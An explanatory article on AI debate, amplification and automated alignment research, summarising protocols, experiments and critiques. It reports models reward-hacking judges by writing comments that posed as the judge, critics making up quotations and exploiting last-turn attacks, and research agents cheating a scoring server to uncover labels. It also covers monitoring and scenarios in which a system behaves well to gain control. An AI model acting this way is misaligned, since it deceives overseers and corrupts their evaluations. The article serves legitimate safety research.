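where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can grow moderately with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which side wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

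The theorem assumes that debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. They ran one simple experiment, in which two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, and debate needs some evidence like this that neither side can invent.

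### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute over primes, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 statements, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but if he challenges a statement at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The argument is too long for the judge to check, but that isn't enough reason to side with Bob, because many correct arguments are also long.

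Beth Barnes and colleagues encountered this "obfuscated argument" problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. They reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often build such an argument. They had no fix and thought the problem might also limit amplification.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the honest side wins with a limited amount of computation, even against a far more powerful opponent, but these rules cover a narrower class of problems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough to write out when an AI judges the steps may become too long when every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge. The debaters then have to explore the argument by splitting claims into smaller ones, and the problem of the hidden flaw returns.

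In prover-estimator debate, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presented in 2025, Bob gives each statement a probability instead of having to find the false one. He could give all 1,000 a probability of 99.9%, which makes the conclusion only about 37% likely if the statements are independent. Alice then picks the statement whose probability she thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues there. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't expect to beat him on any statement.

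If Alice is right, all 1,000 statements are true, but Bob's estimate for each is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by exposing the error. The protocol's guarantee therefore applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences.

The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues keeps this restriction but simplifies the game. In their example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers on it are sound and support it. The judge would accept a majority. If her conclusion is wrong, at most half of the papers are sound and support the assumption, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she listed as supporting it ((1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4). Bob can pick one of the listed papers at random and has at least a one-in-four chance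 of catching her.

If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that her argument is this sensitive. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. In a debate with d levels of claims, Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels that is 1/64, so 300 repetitions would catch a false claim about 99% of the time. Checking every branch, with 99 papers or sub-claims at each level, would take 970,299 checks.

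In the new protocol, honest play is the best strategy for both sides on each question, whatever the opponent does. The earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

A long mathematical proof is close to the worst case for these rules, because one false step invalidates it, which makes ρ as large as the number of steps. Lean can check such proofs, whereas the stable-argument protocols suit conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, as many in social science and medicine do. In principle, the protocols would therefore complement checkers.

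None of these results shows that training will find the good strategies they describe. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that learn what the judge accepts only by seeing its verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply the number of mistakes needed to learn. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that takes d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k if the judge errs k times. With ordinary labelled data, by contrast, the learner's error rate would approach the rate of wrong labels.

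### Amplification on one question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested amplification on five puzzles. One of them gives a table that sends every number from 1 to 64 to another number in that range, and asks where a number ends up after several steps. Suppose the question is where 5 lands after eight steps. A supervisor can split it in two:

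1. Where does 5 land after four steps? The model answers 12.
2. Where does 12 land after four steps? The model answers 40.

The supervisor concludes that the answer is 40, and the model learns through training to give this answer directly. In the next round, the model can answer eight-step questions to help the supervisor with a 16-step question. If the model starts with single steps, which anyone can read off the table, it reaches 64 steps after six doublings, and the training never needs an answer key.

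The supervisor doesn't have to split every question either, because a second model learns to imitate the way the supervisor splits them. In the experiments, this model needed tens of thousands of examples, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. Models trained by amplification learned to solve the puzzles almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

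The supervisor in these experiments was a short program written for each puzzle. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore did not test whether people can split up the messy questions they care about. Christiano and Amodei wrote in OpenAI's announcement that they were working on scaling the method to more realistic problems.

Tests with human judges went less well. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable. A person who sees only one step often lacks the context to know whether it matters.

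Debate avoids part of this work. Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that amplification hands all the subtasks of planning a trip to copies of the model, whereas in debate two models each propose a destination and criticize the other's. The judge then has to follow only the disputed branch. The recent experiments below all test debate or criticism, not amplification as Christiano and colleagues first described it.

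Amplification's basic loop has reappeared under other names. DeepSeek's method for labelling proofs without experts has much the same structure, because it trains the grader to directly give the verdict reached by combining many runs.

### Debates about a hidden text

Most early experiments measured whether debate helps a judge answer a question, not whether it trains a better model. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. For comparison, researchers used "consultancy", in which one model argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time.

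In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the models that argued. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell as the consultants improved, whereas in debate it rose as the debaters improved. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it was unusually easy to fool, which weakens the comparison.

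*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the test with a better-calibrated judge and a Llama model trained to debate by arguing against itself. The judge's verdicts still became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, and debate was the only method for which this improvement was significant.

In a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, judges had the same information as the debaters on many tasks. Weak models judged stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, and debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than when the text was hidden from the judge. An informal replication with seven models found that debate did not consistently beat a judge working alone. The link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges also disappeared when the judge lacked reasoning ability rather than information.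 Khan's team had also found a smaller advantage for debate when judges could read the story. Much of debate's early success thus seems to have come from debaters finding the right quotation, which doesn't help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow it.

Debate may improve people's judgments more than those of weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 507 people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In the main comparison, their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Even after the debates, the judges were wrong roughly two times in five, so a reward based on their judgments would be very noisy.

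### A critic for the weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) asked whether debate could supply the labels that training needs. A strong model wrote an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the defence. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They used the correct answers only to score the judge, and did not train any model.

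The table shows how much the critic improved the judge, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |

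The two small changes could be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

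Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Reducing wrong acceptances helps training more than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model a mistake, while rejecting a right one mostly slows its learning. Nearly all the improvement came from one independent criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The experiment therefore supports having a second model look for errors more than it supports long debates.

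Arcadia Alignment, a research group, also found in 2026 that a critic helps. It imitated training by generating 50 answers to each of 28 questions on code, puzzles and Lean proofs, then selecting the ones that a weaker judge scored highest. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off. On the programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. When a critic took part, accuracy rose. Adding a round of rebuttal helped further on code and puzzles but made results worse on Lean.

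However, selecting the most damaging criticisms brought no significant gain over using an ordinary critic. If this holds in real training, developers could leave the critic untrained and would not need the contest between two improving opponents that is central to the original proposal.

### Training against a model judge

The largest test of debate as a training method came in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the reward. The judge here was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed.

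Alice writes a solution, and Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticizes it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favor Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy, but used it to assign rewards only in a separate RLVR run.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
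|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, or about two percentage points. Later in training, without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice had learned to write comments that pretended to be from the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, so developers without an answer key would not have to guess when to stop training.

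When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic helped less. Letting Alice write a rebuttal made up for much of the loss. The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, and training brought her accuracy back to about the usual level. However, training a model to ignore a prompt is much easier than removing a habit it learned in earlier training.

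The standard instructions told Bob, the critic, to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for beating Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will by default teach the models to exploit the judge.

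Wells and colleagues saw this happen in a smaller project around the same time. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge, and used the known answers only for scoring. The solutions became more accurate, and in the run with the weaker judge their final accuracy was between those of consultancy and RLVR. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. Solutions can apparently improve even when the verdicts get worse, perhaps because the judge is still slightly more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one.

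Kenton and colleagues disagree with Arcadia Alignment about the critic. In Kenton's preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Arcadia only selected among answers that an unchanged model had written, so the model could not learn a trick that works against the same critic on every question. Real training can reinforce such a trick, and a fixed critic would never adapt to it.

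The one attempt to train the recursive kind of debate that the theory describes failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY. Stronger models judged whether the sub-claims were true, and their verdicts determined both the rewards and the scores. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward rarely rose above zero. Guan and Hou see a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, but models this small probably couldn't play the game well enough to learn from it. In the main experiment, the prover hardly changed from the original model, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

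### Debate beyond checkable tasks

Every training experiment described here used tasks with known answers, because researchers needed those answers to measure success. On such tasks, developers would do better to use the answers as rewards, as the RLVR result shows. Debate is meant for tasks without known answers, and the best-known report on those is discouraging. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that Anthropic's researchers "haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", although their scalable oversight work had focused on them for much of 2025.

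Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If an expert's label records a quick impression of, say, which of two stories is better, an hour of argument may not help a judge match it. The result would then be partly a measurement problem. Researchers need fuzzy questions whose answers are hard to reach by argument but become known some other way, and few such questions exist. The post doesn't list the methods the team tried, so it is evidence about scalable oversight in general more than about debate.

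Results on mathematics may overstate or understate how well debate would work elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones where no objective answer exists. But their judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. When a debater found a real flaw, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself to see whether the answer was correct. In the theory of debate, the judge only has to confirm the flaw, which would be easier.

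Debate has also received far less computing power and engineering work than RLVR, which the industry has been refining since early 2025. Kenton and colleagues used one mathematics dataset and debates of two or three turns. Nobody has trained strong models on debates that break a long piece of work into smaller and smaller claims, so the part of the theory with the largest expected benefits has hardly been tested. The experiments do support a more modest method, in which a second model criticizes an answer before a judge scores it, but its measured gains so far are much smaller than those from automatic checkers.

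OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all worked on debate. In 2023, Anthropic described a version in which the judge is also trained, using questions with known answers. A small supply of testable claims might keep reviewers accurate in a similar way. But none of the studies above reports using debate to train a released model, and Kenton and colleagues call their results an early step. A laboratory could still be using debate this way, because laboratories publish little about their training.

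The closest published case is DeepSeekMath-V2. Li and colleagues call its training "debate-like" because one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. However, no model earns a reward for beating an opponent. The second critic learned from experts' ratings of whether the reported faults were real, so DeepSeek did not have to rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

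## Alignment research done by AI

Debate is one of many ideas in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The field has far more ideas than researchers to test them. In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did some of this research, each time trying to improve a numerical score. Much of the field has no such score, and a mistake there could lead a company to release a dangerous system that it believes is safe.

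### Agents that improved weak supervision

The first experiment, published in April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems that understand more than they do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people had preferred.

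The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on true labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from the true labels. A student that reaches 75% with only the teacher's help has a PGR of 0.75.

Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, could propose methods, write code, train the student and share their findings. They could not see the true labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work costing about $18,000. Another of their methods, which reached 0.75, scored each training example partly by whether similar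 examples had the same label, then trained the student on the highest-scoring half.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well on code, with 0.47. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary says the team tested the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the method tested was one that had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence of how the method that reached 0.97 would perform.

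The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't predicted. An agent could change a single prediction, resubmit and see whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the harder questions set aside to test generalization, so a good result on such questions doesn't prove that a method is sound.

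### Agents that reduced known failures

The second experiment, published in August, used a different kind of score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents could choose the training methods and data, and had about 30 minutes of computing time per method to train a small open model. They could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

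For each benchmark, the team measured what percentage of the gap a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean of these percentages across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 40% of the gaps scores 54%. If a method fails to improve on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, even if it closes 90% of the gap on each of the others.

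The agents made progress on all ten problems. Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. On deception, 28 human researchers closed 20% of the gap. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' 85% is the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the two results as directly comparable.

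For all ten problems, the top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This generalization depended on using several benchmarks at once. When agents worked on one type of attack using a single benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and they worsened results on a third.

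The team also used a tool called Petri to run the kind of automated audits Leike relied on. Petri scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The table shows results for deception and for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document.

| Method's rank on the benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
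| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. After that, the agents kept raising the benchmark score, but the models became little or no safer in the audits. The team tested only four methods for each problem, so this may not hold generally.

Scores for following instructions fell with all ten methods, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". These drops passed the team's check because it could reliably detect only larger ones. The later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), removes "reliably" from the title and calls the human ideas "one-shot". In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 points, but the team's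 rules excluded it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. The best attempt that met the rules scored 22.

To discourage cheating, the team made agents describe each method before they saw its results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. A later review by AI found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the reviewing models may have missed other cases.

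Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more promising than the failed trial on Sonnet 4. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose the training data.

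### Leike's case for automation

Jan Leike had made the case for such research in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, before either experiment appeared. He starts by observing that researchers can already measure progress in many areas, using PGR for weak supervision, automated audits for released models, and simulated attacks for methods of controlling untrusted models. Elsewhere, they could write a rubric, let agents optimize for it, and fix it until it is hard to exploit.

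People would need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Experts could read and understand the model's work because it would be in their own field. Leike argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model at their level can too.

Leike accepts that some parts of research might be hard to automate, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing. But he argues that such choices take little of his team's time, and that agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

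The two experiments support the claim that agents can make progress on alignment problems that can be scored. Wen and colleagues also found that understanding and checking the agents' ideas was much quicker than inventing them would have been, which fits Leike's expectation that people can read the work. No experiment has tested the last step, which assumes that people could solve the problem given enough time, that the agents would finish soon enough, and that somebody would recognize a correct solution. Leike counts automated alignment research among the hard fuzzy tasks, on which his team had made little progress.

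Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, supports automating alignment research but doubts that people can leave the hard parts to AI. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that researchers can still read what today's models do and recognize bad behaviour, so success with these models is weak evidence of success with systems too complex to review. Developers also have to align the automated researchers before relying on them, which may require solving some of the same problems. And if people stop working on the hard parts, they won't know what to ask the automated researchers for or how to tell whether they are succeeding.

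### Scores that miss the hard part

A reader of Leike's post called using PGR to measure progress a "type error", writing that researchers can compute it but it doesn't reflect the hard thing they want to study. In the first experiment, for example, the agents' methods trained the student without true labels, but the agents chose those methods by submitting predictions to a server that had the labels. A company supervising a system beyond human understanding would have no such server.

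A small teacher model may also make different mistakes from a human expert. A 4-billion-parameter student is unlikely to identify and exploit its teacher's weaknesses, as a much more capable system might. PGR can still help researchers discard methods that fail even under these easier conditions.

### Mistakes shared by related models

Jacob Pfau of UK AISI raised a different concern in a comment on Leike's post. Science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other's work. If copies of one model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research, they might all make the same mistake without noticing it. Research also involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot and which results look interesting, so people cannot pick out the doubtful parts and check only those.

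Leike agreed that shared errors were worth worrying about, but he expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, so they could spot a repeated mistake and change the agents' instructions. He thought most of the small judgements didn't matter much. He also thought developers could collect training data from alignment researchers for research at a human level, and he left the question of how to go far beyond that level to the automated researcher.

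The experiments offer some support for Pfau. In the second, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. When the team gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Relying on one technique leaves fewer independent results to compare, though it doesn't mean the methods make the same mistake.

Leike's answer also depends on how much people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, of which people read about 50. These are checks for misconduct, and Anthropic may review important research findings much more closely. But companies have a reason to cut every kind of review, since waiting for a person takes up about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions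 at Anthropic.

### An overconfident safety assessment

In May 2026, Pfau and three colleagues at UK AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, developed the objection further. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of whether the next system is safe, even if they are not trying to sabotage anything.

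This could happen through mistakes in individual studies. Researchers can't directly measure how a future system will behave once it has the chance to do serious harm, so they test substitutes, such as honesty on a benchmark, and judge how much the results mean. If people's judgement is unreliable here, training agents to satisfy reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

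The assessment could also be wrong even if every study is sound on its own terms. Suppose a new system is dangerous, and each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing this. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million cases. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all ten would miss the danger if it were. The chance of missing the danger is then at least 5%, about 500,000 times as high, no matter how many more studies based on that theory are added.

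Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains errors from shared assumptions. They expect the problem to be worse with AI because the agents share weights and training data and can produce far more studies than people can compare. They describe what could go wrong but do not estimate how likely it is. They also identify a gap in existing oversight methods. Debate, for instance, can break an assessment into smaller claims, but current versions have no good way to combine the probabilities of those claims when they share unknown errors.

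### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

In most fields, a mistaken theory eventually leads to a prediction that fails. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments and a better theory undermined it. Alignment researchers can't always safely wait for such a failure.

Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI system would misuse control of the national electricity grid. It could find out by giving the system the grid, but if the system did misuse it, the harm would already be done and people might not be able to take back control. Testing the system on a simulated grid would be safe, but it might recognize the simulation and behave well. The government could instead let it run a single real substation, with engineers ready to step in, but a system that wanted the whole grid would have good reason to run the substation perfectly.

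*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at UK AISI, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". As a test gets closer to the real situation, its feedback becomes more informative, but the test becomes more dangerous. Everyone would agree on whether the system had misused the grid, whereas people can disagree about a philosophical argument. Time and money alone would not settle the question safely, though they would for a diet whose effects take years to appear.

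Hubinger suggests practising on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Since the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether their tests detect it. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish such models from production ones. Researchers learned this without giving a dangerous system any power, but they still have to judge whether a flaw they built on purpose resembles one that might arise by itself.

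### Whether capabilities research will pull ahead

Capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable, has much safer feedback. It may be hard to tell in advance whether a training idea is good, but benchmark scores eventually show whether it worked. A company developing an AI trader can test it with pretend money and then with small real sums. According to the UK AISI note, if AI speeds up capabilities research much more than alignment research, automated alignment could fail even if the problem is solvable in principle.

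AI research is speeding up. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. They also cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with help from its internal AI. But these figures don't separate safety research from capabilities research, so they can't show that safety research is falling behind. Both kinds of researcher use the same coding agents, and Claude already writes almost all of the research code, according to Leike's post.

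Chen and colleagues are concerned that alignment could keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about half an hour of training and the benchmarks already existed. More serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

The UK AISI note points out that a difference in speed is dangerous only if models reach a given level of capability before researchers have solved alignment for it. Whether that happens depends partly on how suddenly models improve. If each model differs only slightly from the last, tests on the old model remain a good guide to the new one, but a large jump could make them useless.

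The worry would be stronger if agents kept improving on scored tasks while experts saw little progress in the agents' open-ended safety research, or if safety methods repeatedly stopped working on the next generation of models. It would be weaker if methods found on small models kept working on much stronger ones, and if audits designed after the methods were found confirmed this. Companies could help by publishing separate figures for how much AI contributes to safety and to capabilities.

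Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing the agents' judgement. Researchers could give agents the notes from a finished project whose results are too recent to be in their training data, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions. In another test, an agent would hide errors in a collection of papers, and reviewers would look for them with help from other agents. Leike's plan to rely on human review would look much weaker if the reviewers missed many of the errors, and stronger if they found nearly all of them, at least for the kinds of error the agent planted.
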